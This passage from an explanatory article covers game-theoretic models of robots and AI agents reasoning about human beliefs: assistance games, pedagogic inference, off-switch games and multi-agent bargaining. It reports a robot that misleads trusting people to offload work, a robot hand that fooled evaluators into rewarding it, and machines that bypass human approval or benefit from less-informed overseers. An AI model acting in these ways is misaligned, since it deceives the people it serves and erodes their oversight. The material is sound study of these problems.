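| Roughly heading for a goal | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The conditions in the bottom row are probably closest to everyday traffic. There, the Deception Game failed or ran out of time in 0.7% of trials, compared with 54.5% for the planner that guarded against every type. Most of that planner's unsuccessful trials exceeded the 10-second limit.

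Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer applies to these approximate solutions. The Deception Game failed in 5.7% of trials even when the person obeyed the rule. The most cautious planner also failed, although its exact version never had, so the approximation itself created danger regardless of what the robot believed about the person.

When the opponent broke the rule, the Deception Game's failure rate rose more than sixfold, to over four times that of the most cautious planner. Across the two deceptive opponents, the Deception Game fails less often than the cautious planner as long as the chance of meeting one who can break the rule is below about 37%. That figure depends on how badly the neural networks approximated the cautious planner, which never failed when the computer could solve the game almost exactly.

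Hu and colleagues also combined the method with an existing neural network that predicts 64 possible paths for another car. In a scene from recorded traffic, a simulated oncoming car suddenly turned left across the robot's path. The Deception Game planner predicted the turn, kept to a lower speed to leave a larger safety margin, and got through safely. A planner that replanned around each new prediction crashed. The test covered only one intersection, so it shows that the method can work with a modern prediction system but gives little evidence of how reliable the combination would be.

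The method also depends on the prediction system not being overconfident. In the Las Vegas crash, a car edging out of a driveway might have kept going or stopped. The Deception Game would guard against both possibilities if the prediction system gave each a probability above ε. But if the system assigned so much probability to the car continuing that stopping fell below ε, the monitor would not guard against the stop that the other driver was about to make.

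## What happens when a person and the machine serving them misread each other?

The Deception Game describes how a robot can plan around someone who may be trying to mislead it. A person using a household robot or a software assistant usually wants it to succeed. The two can still fail if the machine misunderstands why the person acts as they do, or if the person misunderstands how the machine will respond.

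Researchers study this with the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff,

r(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the current state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ is the objective. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates it by watching what the person does. In Harsanyi's terms, θ is the person's type, but here both players want whatever that type wants.

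Sharing a payoff gives the person a reason to make θ easy to infer, but to do that they need to know what the machine believes and how it will interpret each action. The machine needs to know whether the person is taking this into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to find the best pair of strategies, but *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) points out that this solution requires both players to be rational and to coordinate perfectly before the game starts.

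### Acting and teaching

A literal person acts only to get the result they want, while a pedagogic person also chooses actions that show the machine what the result should be. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

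Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, so it puts the probability that grass is allowed at

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic. If the person doesn't cross the grass, the robot puts the probability that they were free to cross it at zero, because a teacher who was free to cross would have done so.

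The robot now has to decide whether to take a shortcut across the grass itself. The shortcut is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and staying on the pavement is worth 0. Even after seeing the person use the pavement, the literal robot takes the shortcut, because it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3, which makes the shortcut worth 1/3 on average. The pragmatic robot takes it only after seeing the person on the grass. If grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are as follows.

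| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.5 | 1 |
| Literal person | 0.75 | 1 |

The pragmatic robot gets everything right with a pedagogic person. But it misses half of its chances to use the shortcut with a literal person, because it takes their casual choice of another route to mean that the shortcut is forbidden.

### Cooking without saying what is for dinner

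Fisac and colleagues built this kind of teaching into an assistance game where a simulated person and robot cook together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. In one scenario, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person waits on the second turn. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach then to keep the salad on track, so it switches to soup. A literal robot fails to infer the right recipe from the same pause.

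The simulated person chooses actions by the same formula the drone used to predict people's steps, so a larger β again means more reliable choices. Here, an action's value is the best result the team can expect after it, given the robot's current belief. An action that corrects a harmful misunderstanding therefore has a high value.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated games with four recipes. They compared the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot with a standard method, in which the person ignores what the robot infers and the robot takes the person's actions literally.

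| Simulated person | Success, literal pair | Success, pedagogic-pragmatic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but both players changed at once, and the simulated people behaved exactly as the robot assumed. In the model, the person can also work out what the robot currently believes. The results show what a well-matched pair could achieve, but not how well the robot would do with someone who cooks without thinking about what it will infer.

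Two partners who want to cooperate can still settle on different codes. In an example from the same paper, a person presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching colours seems natural, but the opposite code works equally well if both the person and the robot use it. If only one does, the robot brings the wrong object every time. The two friends at the station had the same problem, but here the machine may also not share the person's sense of what is natural.

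Computing these strategies is also hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the full calculation as still intractable for a robot that has to act in real time, and looks for simpler strategies that preserve the cooperation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead gives efficient algorithms that let the two players learn nearly optimal strategies through repeated interaction. One of those algorithms is for the person, though, and real people learn in their own ways.

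### Which mistake is safer?

A robot often can't tell whether somebody is teaching it. Milli and Dragan proved that if it has to guess, one mistake always leaves the pair at least as well off as the other. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pragmatic robot, and U for the shared payoff. In any game with a shared payoff,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

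The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- The pragmatic robot is, by definition, the best response to a pedagogic person, so no other robot does better with that person.
- A pedagogic person adjusts their behaviour to help a literal robot. The theorem assumes only that this doesn't make things worse, so the person can be far from perfect as a teacher.
- The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with them.

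A literal robot takes a person's actions at face value, while a pragmatic robot assumes the person is choosing actions to teach it. A literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with someone who isn't teaching. This is because the literal robot still benefits from teaching it doesn't fully understand, whereas the pragmatic robot can read messages into actions that weren't meant to convey any.

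This makes the literal robot the maximin choice of the two, since its worst payoff is never lower, but it isn't necessarily better on average. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic. The literal robot's mistake also has the larger regret there, 0.5 compared with 0.25, because the robot doesn't make full use of a clear lesson. The theorem ranks the pair's payoffs and doesn't measure how much a correct assumption would have added.

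Milli and Dragan also tested the two interpretations on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching their demonstration, so they had a reason to teach. This second group tended to visit more of the safe colours, and sometimes looped over safe tiles repeatedly.

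The researchers then had literal and pragmatic robots guess the rules from these recordings. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pragmatic robot had outperformed the literal one.

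Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70% of the participants who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify. The participants also believed they were teaching another person, and might have taught a robot differently.

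A better model of the person may not stop the machine from misreading them. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's moves much better than either model alone, but giving this mixture to the robot didn't improve its guesses about what people wanted. They also proved that a model can predict behaviour more accurately than another and still be worse for inferring what someone wants.

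The proof works with any labels, so nine recorded meals can illustrate it. Three were soups, and the cook began two of them by reaching for a pot and one by reaching for a knife. Six were salads, of which two began with a knife and four with a bowl. The first model has these frequencies exactly right. The second matches it for soup but wrongly has two thirds of salads beginning with a knife. The robot assumes that soup and salad are equally common. When a cook reaches for a knife, the first model gives even odds, while the second gives salad a probability of 2/3. Two of the three cooks who began with a knife were making salad, so the less accurate model gives the better inference.

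It does so because the second model's error happens to cancel out the robot's wrong prior. Salads were twice as common as soups in the recordings, and with the right prior, the first model would also have given 2/3. A designer who improves only one part of a robot's picture of people can therefore make the robot worse at understanding them.

### When a robot takes advantage of trust

People also form beliefs about the machine. If someone asks a robot for two plates from the kitchen and it brings one, that person may conclude that carrying two is hard for it. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study what happens when a robot knows that people reason this way. In their setting, the robot and the person may have different objectives, so this is not an assistance game. The robot knows both objectives, but the person knows only their own.

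In the paper's example, they set a table together in two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry at once. Both get 1 point for every plate on the table at the end. Carrying u plates in one turn costs the robot 0.2u² and the person 0.25u², so each would rather the other did the work. The robot's plan depends on which of four models of the person it uses:

- **Nash:** The person already knows the robot's objective, so there is nothing to convey.
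- **Optimistic:** The robot can make the person believe in any objective it likes.
- **Bayesian:** The person is uncertain, but reasons fully about why the robot might want to influence them.
- **Trusting:** The person is uncertain, and assumes that the robot acts as if they already knew its objective.

A robot that isn't trying to influence anyone will carry two plates instead of one if 2 − 4c > 1 − c, where c is its cost of effort. That is true when c is below 1/3. A person who trusts that the robot isn't trying to influence them, and sees it bring one plate, therefore concludes that c is at least 1/3, although c is really 0.2.

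| Robot's model of the person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Bayesian, person fairly sure that c is low | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Bayesian, person very unsure about c | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

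The robot gains 0.4 by misleading a trusting person instead of acting openly, while the person loses 2 and the table ends up a plate short. The last row shows that careful reasoning isn't enough to prevent this, because a person who knows the robot may be bluffing, but has little idea how much effort reduces its payoff, still can't tell a bluff from a real limitation.

Misleading behaviour doesn't always hurt the person. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. The robot that assumed trust began by pushing the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person that it gave the goal little weight, so the person took over. This left both of them better off overall. But when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the wrong-way push could waste effort, and robots that used the Nash and optimistic models could do better. The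 robot's plan to exploit a false belief relied on its own belief that the person would learn from its actions.

They then tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pole on a moving cart. The robot's objective included keeping people involved as well as keeping the pole upright. It helped throughout in half the trials and deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start of the rest. When it unbalanced the pole, people controlled the cart for significantly more of the time, but the pole stayed upright for less.

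The survey suggests that the volunteers were also misled. They felt about equally sure that they understood both robots, averaging 5.45 and 5.05 out of 7. But when asked whether the robot shared their goal of keeping the pole upright, they gave the helpful robot 5.60 and the other 3.45. This evidence has two weaknesses. A falling pole needs more attention whatever people think of the robot, so the extra effort may have had little to do with trust. The volunteers were also partly right, since the robot did have an aim they didn't share.

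### Requests based on a wrong picture of the machine

A user's false beliefs about a machine can distort a request even when the machine has no reason to mislead them. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that such beliefs are a basic cause of badly specified goals. People ask for whatever they think will get the machine to do what they want. If they are wrong about what it can do or how it will plan, they may leave out something important.

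In one example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are stale ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and a robot that follows the request literally will use them. The user also explains that the robot should fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good leaves from the top, but doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

The impossible plan is still useful. If the robot knows what the user believes about it, it can work out how the kitchen would look if the plan had succeeded, with a cup of tea made from good leaves and a ladder beside the cupboard. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that this result would satisfy the user, so it must include everything the user wants. The robot then asks about the details the request left out and learns that the user cares about the leaves but not the ladder, so it can look for another way to reach the good leaves.

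Asking "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't work, because the user doesn't mention the water or the quality of the leaves for the same reason: they can't imagine the robot doing anything else. Mechergui and Sreedharan measured how much computation their method needs, but did not test whether real users' plans are this informative.

A robot can sometimes prevent a person from forming a false belief. In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami describe a person and a robot cooking pasta. While the person is in another room fetching the pasta, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When the person returns, they can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so they may add more salt.

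Favier and colleagues' planner keeps separate records of the facts and of what the person probably believes. It distinguishes facts that anyone can see at any time from facts that a person learns only by watching the action happen. If the planner foresees a false belief that would affect a shared cooking task, the robot can either tell the person that it added the salt or wait to add it until they are back in the kitchen. It doesn't correct harmless mistakes, such as a mistaken belief about whether the counter is clean. They proved that the method is sound and complete, and tested it on three simulated tasks. The proofs assume that the planner correctly models what people notice, but someone looking at a phone in the kitchen could also miss the robot adding the salt.

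### Feedback on something that didn't happen

False beliefs matter even more when people train a machine by judging its behaviour. In an early experiment by OpenAI researchers, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only positioned between the camera and the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

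Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval then counts in favour of grasping the ball, which is what the evaluator meant to reward.

They describe each piece of behaviour by how strongly it shows certain features, such as "the code works" or "the code has a security flaw". The evaluator attaches a value R(ω) to each feature ω. The true value of the behaviour and the evaluator's score are then

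true value = Σ λ(ω) R(ω), score = Σ ε(ω) R(ω),

where λ(ω) is the strength of the feature and ε(ω) is the strength the evaluator believes it has. If the machine knows ε, it can work backwards from the scores to the values.

Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points for working code and subtracts 5 for a security flaw. Two programs work but have one flaw each, and the evaluator notices only one of the flaws, so the programs score −3 and 2. A machine that assumes the evaluator noticed both flaws might average the scores to −0.5 and conclude that the penalty is only 2.5 points. A machine that accounts for the missed flaw can infer the correct penalty of 5 from the other program's score.

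An evaluator who never notices flaws gives the same scores whether they hate flaws or love them. The machine can't learn which is true from any amount of this feedback, even if it knows exactly what the evaluator believes, and it could end up rewarding flaws. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the features the evaluator believes they have seen are varied enough that the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of them. In their version of the example, adding one program with an obvious flaw is enough.

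In practice, nobody can list everything an evaluator believes, but Lang and Forré show that a less exact model can do the same job if it covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows. The covering model must also leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, which may already contain the concepts people use. This suggestion is untested, since the paper contains theorems and worked examples but no experiments.

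A machine that models its evaluators can also make a new kind of mistake. If it wrongly thinks an evaluator noticed a flaw, it will take their approval as a sign that flaws don't matter.

### Leaving the decision to the person

A person who can't correct a machine's beliefs may still be able to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a machine would allow this. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

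Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows their own preferences will allow the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 6 on average. In general, a machine that is uncertain about an action's value to a person loses nothing by deferring to them if they are well-informed and rational.

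The result depends on what the machine believes about the person's judgement. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. If the person makes the right decision with probability c, deferring is worth 10c − 4, so deferring is better only when c is above 0.6. If c is really 0.95 but the machine thinks it is 0.55, the machine will act without asking and get 2 on average instead of 5.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's related result that a machine with a wrong prior about a person's rationality or values can resist correction even in an assistance game.

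The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a machine has some code that will delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

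| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4, because the two also gain 3 from legacy code on version 1.0. The best plan has the machine bypass the person half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

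Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can mean that the machine should defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine should always ask if the person sees only the first digit, but should run one kind of code without asking if the person sees the full number. The machine then asks only when it has the other kind, so the person can use the full number to make a finer decision about that code.

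Letting the machine send messages can have the same effect. If it can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But in some games with a limited set of messages, adding one more means the machine defers much less under the best plan.

The unexpected effects remain when the person ignores what a request reveals. Giving such a person more information can even lower the payoff, so a machine could have a reason to keep them less informed.

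Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and for stepping in. There too, a request can reveal what the machine has seen, but only if the machine doesn't make the same request in every situation.

A machine that bypasses the person in these games is still maximising their shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may not capture everything the person cares about. Their theorems also assume that both players know the payoffs in every situation. Suppose the machine is wrong about one of them, and the person really loses 10, not 1, when legacy code runs on version 2.0. The machine's plan then loses 0.5 on average instead of gaining 7/4. The person would have refused if the machine had asked, but in this case it doesn't ask.

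## How can bargaining agents avoid costly conflict when their beliefs do not match?

In an assistance game, the person and the machine want the same result, but agents that negotiate for different owners usually don't. Even so, both sides would prefer any of several agreements to a strike, a lawsuit or a war. Each side has a reason to demand a lot if it expects the other to give way, and both can expect this at the same time.

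Suppose A and B must divide 100, and each can demand either 60 or 40. They choose at the same time. If both demand 60, they fight. Otherwise, each gets what it demanded.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | −20, −20 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

Let p be A's probability that B will demand 40. Demanding 40 gives A 40 for certain, while demanding 60 gives it an expected 60p − 20(1 − p), or 80p − 20. Demanding 60 therefore has the higher expected payoff when p is above 75%. If A and B each think there is an 80% chance that the other will demand 40, each expects 44 from demanding 60. Both then demand 60 and get −20, although either could have had 40 by demanding 40.

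Agents that bargain with each other every week can learn from such a result. But a war or bankruptcy may leave no second round, so the agents' initial beliefs matter a great deal.

### Priors that do not fit together

Jesse Clifton's 2020 essay *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* considers several developers who each release an agent to act for them. The agents may follow different equilibria, so agents from two teams could clash even if each team trained its own agents to treat one another fairly. Clifton also describes a less familiar difficulty, the prior selection problem, in which agents have to start from some belief about each other's private information and reasonable developers may give them different ones.

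For an agent whose beliefs are a complicated property of a neural network, there may be no obviously right prior. Other agents' private information is also hard to learn from observation. Even if each prior is sensible in isolation, an agent may not know its opponent's prior. Clifton notes that the agents could even model the interaction as different games, as in a hypergame.

In his example, a threatener demands resources from a target and warns that it will otherwise do something dire. The threatener may have committed itself to following through, or it may be bluffing. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. It should then give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed is above 10%. A threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to give in, and that expectation depends on what it thinks the target believes.

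Suppose the threatener thinks the target assigns a 30% probability to the commitment being real, but the target assigns only 5%. The threatener commits, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

If both agents worked from the same known probability, no threatener would commit in vain. The target would still have to pay whenever that probability was above 10%, so a common prior would prevent the harm but not the extortion. Preventing the harm also doesn't require a common prior. A threatener that knew the target's figure was 5% would not have committed, however wrong it thought that figure was. The damage comes from a mistaken second-order belief, as it did when the hurried driver assumed that A could tell it was in a hurry.

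Developers could avoid the problem by building one agent together or by choosing all their agents' designs jointly. Clifton also suggests a more modest agreement that covers only high-stakes encounters. The developers could agree on a formula that scores how well each agent's probability fits the evidence both agents have seen. Both agents would then use the probability with the best score, even if they had different goals and learned in different ways. They could not simply average the probabilities they report, because the target would gain by understating its own.

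Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, replied in the comments that the underlying problem is that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. He argued that developers who could coordinate closely enough to set their agents' priors could also tell each agent whom it would face. Even one well-informed agent would help, since a threatener that could predict a refusal would not commit to its threat. Shah worried that a theory of priors and equilibria would encourage solutions that work only for ideal reasoners. He also doubted that both agents could have complete beliefs about each other, because A's beliefs about B would have to include B's beliefs about A, so A would also need beliefs about itself.

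Another commenter, Michael Dennis, answered that an approach like Harsanyi's already deals with this circularity, even without a common prior. The agents only have to agree on which situations are possible, not on how probable each one is. Clifton agreed that a common prior removes the circularity, but pointed out that somebody still has to choose that prior. The discussion also raised a practical objection to Shah's view. Developers may be able to agree on a few general rules without being able to describe every partner and situation their agents will meet.

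Shah's description fits the threat well, because knowing one fact about the target would have prevented the harm. It is less helpful in the demand game. Each agent would demand 40 if it knew the other was going to demand 60, but they can't both wait to see what the other has chosen.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

Agents can also fail to agree when neither is wrong about any fact, because they may use different standards of fairness. Suppose one possible deal gives A 4 and B 1, and another gives each of them 2. The first has the larger total, and the second is more equal. Tossing a coin between the deals gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, another well-known standard. A and B may therefore insist on different deals even if they understand each other's payoffs.

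Some bargaining problems have an obvious compromise. If one deal gives A 3 and B 2 and another gives A 2 and B 3, choosing between them with a fair coin treats both sides alike and wastes nothing. Asymmetric problems are harder because impartial standards can recommend different outcomes, and the agents may disagree about which standard to use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement. Impartial standards still rule out some outcomes. For example, none would favour a deal that gives A 1 and B 11 over one that gives A 15 and B 10.

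Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In two asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners who had the same standard of fairness, and much worse with those who had a different one. In one of these games, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

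The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If an agent detected that its partner was following a different standard, it picked another at random from its own set. It punished only behaviour that it recognised as cheating. In the simpler game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets shared no standards.

An agent gives up bargaining power by being flexible. If it accepts either the largest total or the more equal division, it will always end up with the equal division when its partner accepts only that. Each agent therefore has a reason to be stubborn, but two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing, much like two agents that both demand 60.

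Questions of fact can't always be separated from questions of fairness. Stastny and colleagues point out that several beliefs may be reasonable given the evidence, so a group may need a norm for choosing a prior as well as one for dividing the gains. Their experiments avoid this problem by giving every agent full knowledge of its partner's rewards.

### Revealing information on conditions

When the problem is missing information, the agents could reveal what they know. Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 in a war, whoever wins. Only A knows whether it is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. On average, war is therefore worth 60 to A and 0 to B if A is strong, and 20 to A and 40 to B if A is weak.

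B can make one offer. Either type of A would accept 60, which would leave B with 40. A weak A would also accept 20, which would leave B with 80, but a strong A would go to war. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is strong, offering 20 is worth 0.7 × 80, or 56, which is more than 40, so B offers 20. If A is strong, it then fights, even though B's estimate may have been reasonable.

If A is strong, it might be able to prove it, but showing B where its forces are could help B destroy them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, a 2023 paper by Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton, addresses this problem with commitments to reveal private information only if the other side's commitments meet certain conditions. A could reveal its strength only if B had committed to accepting a particular division for each level of strength and to using the information for nothing else.

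One such division gives A what it would have expected from war plus 10, and gives B the rest.

| | Strong A, B | Weak A, B | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offer, nothing revealed | 60, 0 | 20, 80 | 56 |
| Conditional disclosure | 70, 30 | 30, 70 | 58 |

Both types of A do better, and so does B on average. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under suitable conditions, agents with such commitments have equilibria that waste nothing, whatever their private information.

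B's prior still affects which terms it will accept. If B thinks there is only a 5% chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 76 to it, so it will want more than 38 of the 40 that peace saves. Some terms are still acceptable to everyone as long as B gives a strong A any chance at all. If B's hypothesis set does not include a strong A, no terms are acceptable to everyone, because B is certain that the low offer will bring it 80.

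Disclosure also can't settle a disagreement about what the information means. Suppose A is strong, and B has seen all of A's forces but still thinks A would win only 30% of the time. B expects 50 from war and A expects 60, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Disclosure also doesn't determine who should get the 40 that peace saves, which is a question of fairness. In Clifton's threat example, proof of a real commitment would have prevented the harm, but only by persuading the target to pay.

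The other side must also be able to check the information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's method requires agents to reveal their models' source code. This may be impractical, and agents from different developers may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

### Replacing the worst outcome

Another remedy makes the disagreement less destructive without resolving it. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, studied people who let representatives play a game for them. Even if these people have no idea how their representatives will play, they can look for safe improvements, meaning new instructions that are certain to leave everyone at least as well off as the original ones would have.

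In the territorial dispute, A and B could agree that if their talks fail, they will simulate the war and honour the result. Suppose A still thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and B thinks its own chance is 70%. A then expects 80 from the simulation instead of 60 from a real war, and B expects 70 instead of 50. Both prefer the simulation, and neither has to change its mind about who would win. They need to agree only that the simulation is accurate and that the loser will accept the result.

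Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016. An agent with a surrogate goal makes itself care about something harmless, such as the survival of a worthless token. Suppose it would give in to threats against the token exactly as often as to threats against what it originally valued. A threatener then loses nothing by threatening the token, and will prefer to do so if that threat is slightly easier to carry out. The agent concedes as often as before, but when negotiation fails, the threatener destroys only the token.

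### Programs that renegotiate

A safe improvement helps only if each side wants to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when agents would want to. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. One well-known program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program.

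The players may still have wrong beliefs about which program the other will submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. This is a weaker condition than self-confirming equilibrium, which also requires that what the players observe matches what they expected.

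Their example has two assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. The meeting takes place only if both choose the same slot.

| What the assistants choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit one of two programs. The flexible one insists on slot 2 unless player 1's program is "always slot 1", in which case it accepts slot 1. The stubborn one always chooses slot 2. "Always slot 1" earns player 1 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the stubborn one. No other program can earn more than 1 against either, so player 1 should submit the stubborn "always slot 1" if it thinks the probability that player 2 is flexible is more than a third. If player 2 reasons in the same way about player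 1, both submit stubborn programs and miss the meeting, even though each program could read the other.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is a renegotiation program, which adds a step to the program a player would otherwise have used. The original program becomes the default. If the other player has also submitted a renegotiation program, each program works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The two stubborn assistants would still demand slots 1 and 2 by default, but they could now settle on slot 3 instead of missing the meeting.

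A player loses nothing by using a renegotiation program if opponents don't treat that program more harshly than the player's default program. When the opponent doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the player gets what the default would have given it. When the proposals match, it gets at least as much. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that players are always willing to use some renegotiation program, provided they choose to renegotiate whenever it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

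The improved outcome can still be bad. In another example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands, but have the systems fight for control without the device.

### The highest floor that anyone can guarantee

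The players still have to propose the same improvement. Player 1 might want to replace the missed meeting with slot 1 and player 2 with slot 2, which would bring back the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, the programs pick a shared outcome that neither player could improve on without hurting the other.

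One benchmark for how much a player should be willing to accept is the Pareto meet minimum, which consists of each player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the scheduling game, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and so is any lottery between them. Each player's lowest payoff in these outcomes is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). Each player would get the same payoff by conceding completely.

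Suppose player 1 will accept any improvement that gives player 2 exactly 1 and gives player 1 between 1 and 3. Player 2 will accept the same with the roles reversed. The only improvement both will accept is (1, 1), so the players choose slot 3.

Player 1 takes no extra risk by accepting these outcomes, because player 2 gains nothing by bargaining harder. The most player 2 can get by doing so is 1, which it could have had by agreeing to slot 1 at the start. If player 1 also offered to accept an outcome worth 2 to each of them, player 2 might refuse every outcome that gave it less than 2, including the one player 1 liked best. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore the most player 1 can offer without giving player 2 a reason to bargain harder.

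Each program has to take the other's set into account. If player 1 accepted (1, 1) from every opponent, the programs might settle on it even when the opponent would have agreed to something better for player 1. So player 1's program first works out what it would have achieved with this opponent, then adds to its set only outcomes that improve on that.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, a player always likes a program extended in this way at least as much as the original. If all players use extended programs, none gets less than the Pareto meet minimum, even if they are badly wrong about which programs they face.

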